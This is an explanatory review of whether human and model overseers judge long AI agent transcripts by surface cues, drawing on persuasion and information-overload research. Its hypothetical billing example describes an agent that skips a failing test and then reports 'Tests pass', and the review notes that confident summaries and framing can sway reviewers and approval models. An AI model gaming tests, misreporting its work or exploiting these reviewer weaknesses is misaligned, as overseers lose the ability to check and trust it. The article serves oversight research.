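# Whether overseers judge AI transcripts by surface impressions as the transcripts grow longer and more complex

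## What it means to judge a transcript by its surface

An overseer of an AI system is a person or program that reads the system's work and accepts, rejects or scores it. When the overseer is a program, it is usually another language model, called a model judge. A chatbot's overseer reviews its answers. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools such as a command line or a web browser, so its overseer reviews a whole course of action. The overseer does this by reading the transcript, the written record of what the agent said and did.

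Transcripts have become very long, and overseers who cannot take in a whole transcript may start to judge it by its fluent writing, confident tone, and signs of thoroughness. This is plausible but hard to test, because overseers who miss more errors in long transcripts, or who judge them more leniently, would produce many of the same results.

### Who reads transcripts, and why

Some overseers supply the feedback that a model learns from. *WebCoder* (2026) describes an agent that learned to build websites this way. Each site that ran earned a quality score, 60% of it from fixed program checks and 40% from a model judge that looked at a screenshot. When the task was to build a site from a written description, the judge also graded whether the site seemed to work, using the screenshot and without clicking anything. A button that looks right but does nothing can earn those marks, though they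 make up about 7% of the score, which limits the damage here. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the larger aim of such feedback, which is that a weaker judge's verdicts can improve a stronger system if the judge can assess it accurately. Methods that aim to let weaker or less informed overseers do this are called scalable oversight.

Evaluators read transcripts because a pass rate doesn't show how an agent passed or failed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at hacking exercises by agents based on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, which would have looked like inability from the pass rate alone. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2025) wanted to know how often models cheat on tests but had far too many transcripts to read by hand, so it gave them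 to a panel of three model reviewers, along with a rubric and notes on the intended solution.

Approval happens while the agent is still working. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked the user before it ran a command, but since August 2026 a model has made these decisions by default on several plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). People who do approve actions often have little to go on. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that the prompt shows a command's text but not its effects, so "python3 setup.py" looks routine whatever the script contains. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that, even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close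 look.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews with developers that identified four ways to oversee an agent: setting limits beforehand, planning together with the agent, watching it live, and reviewing the work afterwards. Only the last two depend on reading a transcript.

### What a transcript contains and how long it runs

According to the AI Security Institute, a typical transcript contains the task instruction, the agent's running commentary, its tool calls (the commands it issued) and their outputs. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader term "log", which also covers the model's reasoning and data such as timestamps and error codes. The reasoning is not always readable. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep by default, and in both, the commands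 and their results are in plain text but the reasoning is encrypted. A reader of such a log can see what the agent did and what it told the user, but has to guess why.

A transcript's tone and polish are mostly in the commentary, which the agent writes itself. The commands and their outputs are usually better evidence of what happened, but they are longer and duller to read.

Length is counted in tokens, chunks of text that average roughly three quarters of an English word. Coding-agent records now often exceed 500,000 tokens, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 25 hours to read that much ordinary prose. *WebCoder* reports a median of 364,000 tokens across 1,556 training sessions, with a tenth of sessions above 903,000 and the longest at 2.02 million. These are estimates, because the software sometimes condenses the agent's history and no single text holds all of it.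 Zhu and colleagues collected logs from the daily work of 43 developers. In those logs, Claude carried more than 467,000 tokens of earlier history at a tenth of its steps, and more than 918,000 at one step in a hundred. Because these figures count steps, long sessions weigh more heavily than short ones.

Most sessions are much smaller than that. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, analysed 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions from one week of June 2026. The median session had 15 model calls and lasted 4.2 minutes, while the top tenth ran past 100 calls and lasted about three hours or more. Research collections vary just as widely, so "long" can mean quite different things in two studies. The coding runs in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) have a median of 36,000 tokens. In *IdeaTrail* (2026), a set of 1,170 records of agents developing research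 ideas, 98.5% exceed 64,000 tokens and the longest has about 256,000. Total prompt tokens are not a useful measure of length. The average Copilot session used well over a million, but each call sends the earlier history again, so the total counts the same text many times.

Dubois and colleagues call reading every transcript in full impractical for large datasets and suggest sampling, including reading only the start and end of some transcripts to cover more of them. This is sensible advice, but the end is also where the agent's own summary of its work tends to appear.

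### Surface and substance

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a billing program that charges customers twice when the connection drops, and to leave the tests alone. The agent reads the payment code, adds a check for repeat charges and runs the program's twelve tests. One fails. The agent then edits the test file to skip the failing test and runs the tests again. Eleven pass and one is skipped. Its closing message is "Fixed the double charge. Tests pass."

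If that message instead read "I have resolved the duplicate-charge defect with a robust idempotency guard, and the test suite is passing," only the surface of the transcript would change. The claims, the actions and the disabled test would be the same. A surface cue is any feature that can change while the correctness of the work stays the same, such as fluency, a confident tone, length, jargon or the number of citations. Substance is whether the claims are true, the reasoning holds and the actions did what the user asked. If the agent had added that it left the tests untouched, the substance would change, because that claim is false however well it reads. Either closing message would also fit a sound version of the transcript, in which the agent corrects its check and all twelve tests pass.

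The substance of a transcript includes how the AI reached its result, as well as the result itself. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an analysis which found that many coding runs that passed their tests did so through brittle trial and error. A reviewer who checked only whether the tests passed would accept these runs.

The wording of real transcripts can also mislead a reader about what the agent did. Partway through the training in *WebCoder*, on tasks where the agent had to copy an existing page, the word "check" rose from 60 to 85 occurrences per 10,000 words of the agent's prose. Over the same period, the share of runs in which the agent used its screenshot tool fell from 80% to 67%. A reviewer who took the talk of checking as a sign of diligence would have thought the agent was inspecting more, when its screenshot use suggests it was inspecting less.

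Some surface cues do carry information, so relying on them is not always a mistake. In *U-Space* (2026), reasoning was longer for wrong answers on all four benchmarks, by a factor of 1.33 to 4.79 at the median, but the overlap was too large to judge any single answer by its length. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that on one set of competition mathematics problems, output length alone separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.965, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A judge who knew no mathematics could do well on that set by distrusting long answers. However, length was the least portable signal the paper measured, so this method may fail on other problem sets.

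*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) shows how such a cue can mislead. For each of 19 coding agents, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%, but hard tasks produce both long runs and failures. Across the 416 tasks that had both successes and failures, successful runs were about 10% longer than failed runs at the same task. A reviewer who marks down long runs would therefore do well when judging runs from many different tasks and badly when choosing between two attempts at one task. Training can also make a cue unreliable. If a judge rewards confident summaries, the agent can learn to write them whether or not its work is sound.

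### Length, complexity and cognitive load

Length and complexity usually rise together, but a transcript can grow longer without becoming more complex. If we added two hundred steps to the billing example in which the agent opens unrelated files, the transcript would be much longer, but the flaw would still be the same single edit, just as easy to recognise for anyone who gets to it.

A transcript can be complex without being very long. Suppose a short transcript includes a check for repeat charges that is correct in itself but fails because of a setting the agent changed ten steps earlier. To catch the flaw, the reviewer has to connect these two facts and know something about payment systems.

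Cognitive load is the demand on the reviewer's attention and working memory. A longer or more complex transcript can raise it, and so can things outside the transcript, such as a ten-minute limit or a second task. Recchia and colleagues cite a review in which load worsened automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right.

The three are hard to separate in ordinary data. *Beyond Resolution Rates* found that every agent it studied had longer runs on harder tasks, so comparing naturally long transcripts with short ones mixes length with difficulty. Padding avoids this problem. *U-Space* used a version of padding to test automatic estimates of a model's uncertainty. The experimenters kept the question and answer fixed and lengthened the reasoning without adding anything that should change the model's certainty. The estimates still changed, some of them in opposite directions.

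The effects of a transcript's length and its surface can also be hard to separate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the model which approves actions sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. The company strips out the agent's prose and the tool outputs so that the approver judges "what the agent did, not what the agent said". When the engineers put both back, the approver did worse on a test set of dangerous actions. They suspect that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. The first explanation is about length and the second is about surface, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

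### Three effects of length, and how to tell them apart

A longer transcript could weaken discrimination, the overseer's ability to tell sound work from flawed work. It could shift the threshold, so that the overseer accepts more or less of everything. Or it could increase cue weight, which is how much polish changes the verdict when the substance stays the same. All three can raise false acceptance, where the overseer accepts flawed work as sound, but only an increase in cue weight is the reliance on surface impressions that people worry about.

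Acceptance rates alone say little. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but if nearly all the commands are safe, a careful reader would approve nearly all of them as well. A more useful number is informedness, which statisticians also call Youden's J:

J = (share of flawed work rejected) − (share of sound work rejected)

An overseer who sorts perfectly has a J of 1. One who accepts everything, rejects everything or flips a coin has a J of 0. A negative J means the overseer does worse than guessing.

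The error rates that Anthropic published for its approver show why J and the threshold need separate attention. A fast first stage blocked 93.4% of real dangerous actions and 8.5% of ordinary ones, which gives a J of about 0.85. The full system, which takes a second and slower look at whatever the first stage flags, blocked 83% and 0.4%, for a J of about 0.83. The J values are almost equal, yet the first stage would interrupt harmless work some twenty times as often. (The dangerous set had only 52 actions, so the small difference in J means nothing. On a larger set of synthetic data thefts the full system comes out ahead, 0.94 to 0.90.)

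The model that graded finished sites in *WebCoder* gave the same mark in three separate passes on 89.8% of checklist items. That makes its verdicts repeatable, but they could still rest on surface impressions, because a judge swayed by the same polish every time would also give consistent marks.

To separate the three effects, write the chance of acceptance as

logit P(accept) = b0 + b1·S + b2·C + b3·L + b4·S·L + b5·C·L

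The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). S is 1 for sound work and 0 for flawed work, C is 1 for a polished transcript and 0 for a plain one, and L is 1 for a long transcript and 0 for a short one. The coefficients then read as follows:

- b0 is the overseer's readiness to accept a short, plain, flawed transcript.
- b1 is how much soundness counts in short transcripts, and b2 is how much polish counts there.
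- b3 is the shift in threshold that comes with length. With this 0-and-1 coding it is the shift for plain, flawed work; coding S and C as −½ and +½ makes it the average shift.
- b4 is the change in how much soundness counts. Below zero, discrimination is weaker in long transcripts.
- b5 is the change in how much polish counts. The fallback claim needs b5 above zero.

Suppose a reviewer accepts 20% of short flawed transcripts, whether polished or plain. The reviewer also sees long flawed transcripts, half of them polished, and accepts 40% of these overall. The reviewer may accept polished and plain long transcripts at the same rate, or may accept the polished ones more often.

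| Flawed transcripts accepted | Polished | Plain | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Long, if detection fell | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Long, if polish moves the verdict | 60% | 20% | 40% |

If the rate is 40% for both polished and plain transcripts, the reviewer catches fewer flaws regardless of polish, so b3 is 0.98 and b5 is zero. If the rate is 60% for polished transcripts and 20% for plain ones, the reviewer is as good as before on plain transcripts and does worse only on polished ones, so b3 is zero and b5 is 1.79, a sixfold increase in the odds of acceptance. A study that reports only the overall rate of 40% cannot distinguish these two reviewers.

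Where detection fell evenly, explaining why requires the reviewer's verdicts on sound transcripts. Suppose the reviewer accepted 80% of short sound transcripts, for a J of 0.60. If the acceptance rate is also 80% for long sound transcripts, J drops to 0.40 and b4 is −0.98, so discrimination is weaker. If the acceptance rate rises to 91%, b4 is zero and the reviewer has only become more lenient. J still falls to 0.51 in that case, so a fall in J alone does not prove weaker discrimination.

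Percentages can mislead about polish in the same way. Suppose polish raises acceptance of short flawed work from 5% to 10%, and of long flawed work from 40% to 58%. On the logit scale, polish has the same effect at both lengths, so b5 is zero and only the threshold for acceptance has changed. In percentage points, however, the effect grows from 5 to 18, which could be mistaken for a greater reliance on surface impressions when the work is long.

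An overseer might also "rely more on surface" in a looser sense. If b4 is below zero and b5 is zero, soundness counts for less as transcripts grow longer while the effect of polish stays the same, so polish has a larger share of the remaining influence. Swapping a plain transcript for a polished one still shifts the odds of acceptance no more than before, though some people would call this a fallback. The remedy would be to help the overseer find errors, since removing the polish would gain nothing extra in long transcripts.

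Estimating all six coefficients requires transcripts in which soundness, polish and length vary independently. In the billing example, the agent either disables the test or corrects the check, its closing message is either plain or polished, and the two hundred idle steps are either included or left out, which gives eight kinds of transcript. Unedited agent transcripts are rarely balanced across these kinds.

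## Experiments that load or distract people while they judge a message

Social psychologists have run experiments of roughly this kind since the 1970s, using persuasive messages instead of transcripts. They vary the quality of the arguments, attach a surface cue such as an impressive author, and make it harder for people to concentrate or give them less reason to. Testing whether people fall back on surface cues when they concentrate less requires doing all three in one experiment, and several of the best-known studies omitted at least one.

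### Two models of persuasion

Most of this work grew out of two theories. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model places people on a continuum according to how much they think about a message. At one end, the central route, they work through every relevant point. At the other, the peripheral route, they ignore the content and go by cues such as the author's status. Where someone falls depends on motivation (whether the issue affects them) and ability (whether they can concentrate). Kruglanski and Thompson write in *Persuasion by a Single Route* (1999) that the model assumes a trade-off in which arguments count for more and cues for less as people think harder.

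Shelly Chaiken argued in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980) that rules of thumb such as trusting experts save effort but may lead to more mistakes, so people use them when saving effort matters more to them than being right. In later versions of her heuristic-systematic model, people can follow a rule of thumb and read carefully at the same time. Careful reading can then override the rule, the effects of the two can add together, or the rule can affect how people interpret the content. People also stop thinking once they feel sure enough for the purpose, so they give an unimportant task little thought unless something doesn't fit. Maheswaran and Chaiken found that people with an unimportant task did read carefully when the message clashed with what the rule of thumb had led them to expect.

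Neither theory comes with an equation, but a rough version makes the prediction easier to see. Let e be the effort a person puts in, from 0 to 1, Q the quality of the arguments, C the cue and h the pull of that cue:

- Elaboration likelihood model: judgement = e·Q + (1 − e)·C
- Heuristic-systematic model: judgement = e·Q + h·C

When distraction lowers e, argument quality loses weight in both models. In the elaboration likelihood model, the cue gains the weight that the arguments lose. In the heuristic-systematic model, the cue gains weight only if careful reading had been keeping h low. Chaiken and her colleagues thought that careful reading usually does this, so in practice both models predict that distracted people will weigh arguments less and cues more. But the heuristic-systematic model also allows for an overseer who loses track of the substance without becoming more impressed by polish.

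The pattern shows up most clearly when experimenters vary motivation. In Chaiken's first experiment, students read an interview in which a university administrator praised or insulted undergraduates and then gave two or six arguments for a proposal, such as sleeping less. Students who expected to discuss the same topic later agreed more after six arguments than after two, and it made no difference whether the man was likable. Students who expected to discuss something else agreed more with the likable man, and the number of arguments made no difference. (The results cover 183 students, after exclusions.)

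In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) found a similar crossover using strong and weak arguments for a compulsory final exam. They attributed the arguments to either the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education or a high-school class. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann also found a similar crossover in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, using magazine advertisements with celebrity endorsers.

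Overseers presumably want to judge transcripts correctly, at least at first, so experiments that reduce people's ability to follow a message are more relevant.

### Distraction and the weight of arguments

Petty, Wells and Brock ran the standard distraction experiment in 1976. Students listened to strong or weak arguments about tuition fees while noting where an X flashed on a screen, and the experimenters varied how often it flashed. Students with little distraction agreed when the arguments were strong and disagreed when they were weak. Distraction made the strong arguments less persuasive and the weak ones more persuasive, until the quality of the arguments no longer mattered.

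In the 1976 experiment, distraction made students discriminate less between strong and weak arguments. A Macmillan textbook figure, *The Effects of Distraction on Persuasion*, also states that heavy distraction "switched them to the peripheral route". But the experiment did not vary any cue that the students could have switched to. Students who lost track of the message and picked a middling answer would have produced the same result. Kruglanski and Thompson call this an inferred interaction, because the researchers observed how distraction changed the effect of arguments and assumed that it would change the effect of cues differently.

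Some experiments tested both whether distraction makes people rely less on argument strength and whether it makes them rely more on other cues. In one, distracted participants relied less on argument strength and more on their current mood, and extra time to think undid both changes. This is the full fallback pattern, but a person's own mood isn't a feature of the message, so the result provides little evidence about whether distracted people rely more on a message's polish.

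*The effects of inoculation, distraction and sensory deprivation on attitude change* (1976) reports a case where distraction failed to increase persuasion, and favours the explanation that distraction works by interrupting counterarguments. If listeners had no counterarguments, there was nothing to interrupt. When someone is reviewing an agent's work, distraction would interrupt the checking. Flawed work should then be judged more favourably, because the reviewer has fewer objections to it, while sound work may be judged less favourably, because the reviewer doesn't get as far as seeing why it is right.

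### Length as a cue

The rule of thumb that matters most for long transcripts is "length implies strength". Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, point out that anyone who follows this rule will find long messages more persuasive than short ones. They cite an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo (1984) in which 168 students read three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, on an issue that would or would not affect them. Students who would not be affected by the issue agreed more after reading nine arguments than after reading three, even when the arguments were weak. For students who would be affected, adding strong arguments increased agreement and adding weak ones reduced it.

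The evidence for this result is mixed. Chaiken's uninvolved students were no more persuaded by six arguments than by two. Perhaps they didn't need a second cue because they could already go by the administrator's manners, or perhaps six arguments didn't seem like many. A follow-up, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, again compared nine arguments with three, and raised involvement by letting students vote on their own final exam questions. The number of arguments had no significant main effect on anything the experimenters measured. The arguments were of moderate quality, which may have hidden an effect among the involved students, but uninvolved students should still have found nine more persuasive.

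### Complex testimony and ambiguous evidence

An experiment with mock jurors comes closer to an overseer's situation, because the jurors had to reach a verdict on technical material that most could not assess. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 people from the Princeton area a one-hour video of a civil trial. A worker claimed that industrial chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer, and each side called one scientist. The defence's scientist was always highly qualified and hard to follow. The worker's scientist had either outstanding or modest credentials, and used either jargon ("hepatomegaly") or plainer words ("liver disease"). The jargon and plain versions of his testimony were about equally long, and four graduate students in molecular biology judged that they conveyed the same information.

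| The worker's scientist | Verdicts for the worker | Average judged probability that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon, outstanding credentials | 11 of 12 | 96% |
| Jargon, modest credentials | 10 of 16 | 49% |
| Plain words, outstanding credentials | 9 of 14 | 53% |
| Plain words, modest credentials | 10 of 12 | 70% |

Credentials made a large difference when the testimony was hard to follow and no reliable difference when it was easy. The fallback claim predicts this result, although the experiment varied the testimony's complexity rather than its length, keeping the substance the same.

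However, the verdicts are weaker evidence than the paper suggests. It reports a p-value of 0.001 for the difference between 11 of 12 and 10 of 16, but Fisher's exact test on those counts gives about 0.18. If complexity is L in the earlier equation, the estimate of b5 from the verdicts is about 2.9, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to nearly six. The probability estimates are more convincing, with an interaction significant at the 0.001 level. But the jurors watched in only 19 groups, and the experimenters assigned conditions by group, so the 54 judgements are not fully independent. Part of the interaction also arises because the modest scientist did better than the outstanding one when the testimony was in plain words, which nobody had predicted.

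There is also some doubt about whether jurors relied on credentials because jargon stopped them from following the argument. They averaged 7.3 out of 10 on a test of the evidence, and the scores did not differ between conditions. Cooper and colleagues think the scores were too high for differences to show. Alternatively, the jurors may have followed the jargon well enough to answer true-or-false questions but not well enough to judge whether the argument was good.

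In the table, jargon also made the scientist far more convincing than plain words did when he had outstanding credentials. Jurors may have taken the difficult language as a further sign of expertise. If so, complexity served as a cue as well as making the content harder to judge. An agent that describes a "robust idempotency guard" could likewise seem more expert while making its work harder to judge.

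Cross-examination might have drawn attention back to the content, but the video had none. Even so, cross-examination and opposing experts help jurors see flaws in research only some of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

Careful readers can also be swayed by a cue if the evidence is open to interpretation. In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (Chaiken and Maheswaran, 1994), people read a text about an answering machine that supposedly came from either *Consumer Reports* or a Kmart brochure. The text made a strong, weak or ambiguous case for the machine. People who thought the task unimportant judged the machine by the source alone. People who thought it important paid attention to the content, and relied on it when it clearly contradicted the source's reputation. When the content was ambiguous, they still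 read it carefully, but they interpreted it more favourably if it supposedly came from *Consumer Reports*.

*The role of mood and message ambiguity* (1994) found a similar bias among people in a sad mood, who tend to read more carefully than happy people. When the arguments were ambiguous, the credible source influenced the sad participants more and slanted their thoughts about the message.

Agent transcripts contain a lot of ambiguous evidence. In the billing example, an agent might skip a test because the test is out of date or because it is inconvenient. A conscientious reviewer who finds the skipped test could still assume it was out of date if the rest of the transcript sounds competent. This effect doesn't depend on the reviewer being overloaded, so reducing their workload wouldn't remove it.

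### Believing claims under load

Load may also make people believe more of what they read, regardless of its surface features. Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read*, proposed that understanding a statement includes believing it at first, and that rejecting it takes further effort. They showed people crime reports in which the colour of the text marked some statements as false. The false statements made the crime sound either worse or more excusable. Some participants also had to watch a stream of digits and respond to every 5. All participants then recommended a prison term.

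Participants without the digit task disregarded most of the false material. They recommended sentences of 7.0 years when it made the crime sound worse and 6.0 years when it excused the crime. Participants with the digit task recommended 11.2 and 5.8 years in the same two cases. The false statements therefore shifted the recommended sentence by about one year without the digit task and by more than five years with it. Time pressure had a similar effect in another of the experiments, where participants judged how much they liked a student.

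If this result carries over to transcripts, a busy reviewer who reads "Tests pass" might keep believing it after seeing output that contradicts it, even if the claim is clumsily worded. Busy reviewers would then accept more false claims overall, but the result gives no reason to expect that being busy makes them more influenced by polish.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from load. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein reported in 2018 that false information of this kind affected people's memory and judgement even without distraction.

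People readily use confidence as a cue. *Unjustified confidence* (Birch, Severson and Baimel, 2020) cites studies in which adults voted for more confident candidates and mock jurors put more trust in confident witnesses. A sensible way to use confidence is to check whether a person tends to be right when they sound sure, which psychologists call calibration. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* (Tenney and colleagues, 2011) found that adults thought less of informants whose confidence had been a poor guide to their accuracy, while children aged five and six did not.

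When the adults had to do a second task at the same time, they became worse at judging whether a speaker's confidence matched their accuracy, which left them with the cruder cue of confidence alone. Someone reading an agent's transcript under pressure could still notice that the agent sounds certain, but would be less likely to remember that it sounded just as certain before its earlier mistakes.

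### Processing fluency

Processing fluency is how easy a piece of information feels to take in, and people tend to treat that ease as a sign of truth. The best-known example is the truth effect, in which people rate an ambiguous statement as more likely to be true when they have seen it before. The effect is well replicated, and a 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues covered 51 studies.

Repetition makes a statement more familiar as well as easier to read, so Reber and Schwarz (1999) varied only how easy the statements were to read. They printed statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true somewhat more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones true about as often as chance.

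Replications have not supported the claim that hard-to-read text makes people think more carefully. In 2007 Alter and colleagues gave 40 students three trick questions in a clear or a faint font, and the students with the faint font made fewer mistakes. Meyer and colleagues (2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect. Making an agent's reports harder to read is therefore unlikely to make reviewers more careful.

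Fluency research supports the idea that smooth presentation can make a claim more believable, but participants usually judge a single trivia statement that they can't check. The studies also rarely compare people under high and low load, so they can't show that smoothness matters more when there is more to read. Jurors in a study by Cooper and colleagues found a distinguished scientist more convincing when he was harder to understand, the opposite of what fluency alone would predict.

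### The case for a single process

Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson think both dual-process models mistake a difference in difficulty for a difference in kind. In their "unimodel", cues and arguments are both evidence, and people reason from them in the same way. "Experts are usually right, and Smith is an expert, so Smith is probably right" has the same structure as "We should ban whatever destroys the ozone layer, and freon destroys it, so we should ban freon." The influence of a piece of evidence depends on how relevant it seems, how much work it takes to extract and when it arrives. Distracted people use whatever evidence is easy to process, and cues seem to have a special advantage only because experimenters have nearly always made them easy.

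Kruglanski and Thompson looked at 13 prominent studies from the dual-process literature. In every one, the cue seemed easier to process than the arguments and never came after them. People typically got a sentence about the author's status followed by several paragraphs of argument.

To separate the difficulty of evidence from its type, one experiment included a long version of the cue about the writer's expertise. Students read a letter in favour of compulsory final exams from a Mr Whittaker, described as an expert on either university curricula or physical education for schoolchildren. Some read this description in two sentences and others in a one-page résumé. Half of the students had to keep a nine-digit number in mind while reading. The table shows how much more students agreed with the letter when Whittaker was the curriculum expert, on a scale from −4 to 4.

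| How students learned of his expertise | Expert's advantage, no load | Expert's advantage, nine-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| Two sentences | 1.09 | 1.86 |
| One-page résumé | 1.86 | −1.08 |

Load eliminated the advantage of expertise when it was presented in a résumé, much as distraction had eliminated the advantage of strong arguments in 1976. The advantage survived in the two-sentence version, and its apparent growth was well within the noise. This matters for the fallback claim because a two-sentence description of an expert is the kind of cue that overloaded people are supposed to rely on. People kept using it under load, but there is no good evidence that they used it more.

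Another of their experiments used only arguments, with no cues. They gave 174 students two one-sentence arguments followed by six longer ones, and varied the strength of each set separately. Students who thought the exams were at least ten years away responded to the strength of the short arguments and not the long ones. Students who thought the exams might start the next year did the reverse. The short arguments therefore had the effect that cues usually have.

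Defenders of the dual-process models could reasonably reply that someone who studies a one-page résumé to decide whether to trust its owner is already thinking carefully, so load should interfere. Petty and Cacioppo had already allowed that a cue can be complicated, and that the same fact can be a cue for one reader and an argument for another. On this view, the dispute is partly about what to call a cue.

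Chaiken and Maheswaran could also say that the résumé biased how students read the letter, as in the answering-machine experiment. Kruglanski and Thompson checked this by asking students to list their thoughts. The résumé's effect came through students' thoughts about exams in general and arguments they came up with themselves, not through their reactions to the letter's arguments. With the two-sentence version, the effect did come through reactions to the letter, as Chaiken and Maheswaran would expect.

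The −1.08 is hard to explain under any interpretation. If load only stopped people from absorbing a résumé, the expert's advantage should fall to zero. Instead, students under load tended to prefer the man with the wrong expertise. An earlier experiment with the same résumé leaned the same way, though not significantly. Each condition had only about 16 students, so this result may be chance, and the other results in the table warrant some caution for the same reason.

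The theories agree that an overloaded reviewer of a long transcript will probably rely on a closing message such as "Fixed the double charge. Tests pass." because it is short, clear and easy to find. The unimodel makes a different prediction about cues that take effort to notice. A reviewer can see at a glance that a transcript is long or that a report has forty citations, but needs sustained attention to notice that the agent's tone has become more guarded over three hundred steps. Under the unimodel, that change in tone should therefore lose influence as the transcript grows, just as a subtle bug does.

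It also follows that substance can compete with surface impressions if it is easy to take in. The line "11 passed, 1 skipped" is as short as the agent's closing message and contradicts the impression that message gives. A reviewer who sees the two side by side, and knows that a skipped test matters, should be able to use that line even under load. If the same line is in the middle of a 400,000-token record, the closing message has an advantage that has little to do with its polish.

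Order may also matter. Most persuasion experiments present the cue first, but an agent's summary usually comes last. Kruglanski and Thompson mention a study by Haugtvedt and Wegener in which people read two opposing messages. The second message had more influence on less involved readers, while the first had more influence on more involved readers. A reviewer whose interest has faded by the end of a long transcript might therefore be especially receptive to the agent's summary.

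### How well the findings hold up, and how far they carry

Large direct replications of these load experiments are hard to find. The closest test compares people who differ in how much they enjoy thinking. In a 1983 experiment, Cacioppo and colleagues found that argument quality mattered more to those who enjoy thinking more, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts. The Many Labs 3 project repeated the experiment at 20 universities in the 2010s and did not find this pattern. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) did find it, using materials and procedures closer to the original. The effect may therefore be real but depend on details of the set-up that people are unlikely to control when they ask a colleague to review a transcript.

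It seems fairly safe to conclude that distraction makes people less sensitive to argument quality, since this effect appeared in the 1976 study and again in the experiment on mood. The evidence that load makes people rely more on cues is weaker. It comes from small experiments such as the mock trial, and the test with a two-sentence cue did not find a reliable increase.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that people must rely more on cues when they rely less on arguments. In *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, Stiff preferred a model by Daniel Kahneman in which mental capacity expands somewhat when a task demands more. If that model is right, people can use arguments and cues together. Stiff's meta-analysis supported two of the predictions he drew from the model.

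Another problem with applying these experiments to agent transcripts is that "argument quality" in them doesn't mean correctness. Petty and Cacioppo counted arguments as strong if they prompted favourable thoughts in test readers, a definition that *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) criticises. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, add that the original research did not separate how desirable an outcome is from how likely it is. One strong argument for final exams was that they had improved teaching elsewhere, and a weak one was that many parents liked the idea. Students could tell these apart without checking any facts. But to find the disabled test in the billing example, a reviewer has to notice an action and work out what it means for a claim made somewhere else.

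The messages were also much shorter than a long transcript. In the 13 studies that Kruglanski and Thompson reviewed, the arguments typically filled a few paragraphs or a five-minute tape. The load came from digits or flashing lights, whereas the load on someone reading a transcript comes from the transcript itself. The mock trial is an exception in both length and source of load, but its hour of video is still short compared with a record that would take 25 hours to read.

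The medium may exaggerate the speaker's role in some of these studies. In a later textbook chapter, Stiff reports that live and video presentations draw more attention to the source of a message than written ones do. An agent's transcript is written and has no face or voice.

Participants in these experiments usually went through the message once before giving an opinion. A reviewer can scroll back, search the transcript for "skip" or rerun the tests. That could make up for much of the distraction, provided that something in the first reading seemed odd enough to check.

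## Experiments that give people more information than they can use

Researchers in consumer psychology and accounting have overloaded people with the material they had to judge, rather than with a second task. Their experiments measure whether decisions get worse as the amount of information increases, and some also track which information people stop using.

### The inverted U

Much of this work goes back to a 1967 book by Harold Schroder, Michael Driver and Siegfried Streufert. Later writers often cite it for the claim that decision quality rises and then falls as people get more information.

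The graph comes from an earlier war game, which Hartmann and Weißenberger (2023) describe in *Information overload research in accounting*. Groups planned the invasion of an island while the experimenters varied how much information the groups received. The experimenters counted how many of each group's decisions built on one another. The count peaked at the same medium load for abstract and concrete thinkers, although the abstract thinkers' peak was higher. Streufert and Streufert likewise say in *Effects of Load Stressors on Performance in a Multidimensional Visual-Motor Task* that intermediate loads are best for strategic behaviour.

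A group can link its decisions together without making good ones, because the many facts it combines may not matter. It can also make the best possible decision from a few facts that do. Hartmann and Weißenberger therefore turn to an account by the accounting researcher E. R. Iselin. In Iselin's account, each relevant fact reduces uncertainty, but by less as facts accumulate, and each one takes effort to handle. Decision quality rises until the effort of handling another fact outweighs its benefit. An irrelevant fact takes effort without reducing uncertainty, so even the first one lowers decision quality. By this reasoning, the two hundred idle steps in the billing example could only hurt a reviewer, while adding the test output to a transcript that lacked it should help.

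The results on accuracy are mixed. Hartmann and Weißenberger conclude that accuracy probably falls once the load passes some threshold, but they list only three studies that found an inverted U, with accuracy rising and then falling as information was added. In one of those, nobody could reach the best answer until the experimenters supplied the extra facts, so the design guaranteed that accuracy would rise at first. Several other studies found no effect. In one by Casey, people predicting bankruptcies did somewhat better when they got balance sheets and income statements as well as financial ratios, but no better when they also got the notes.

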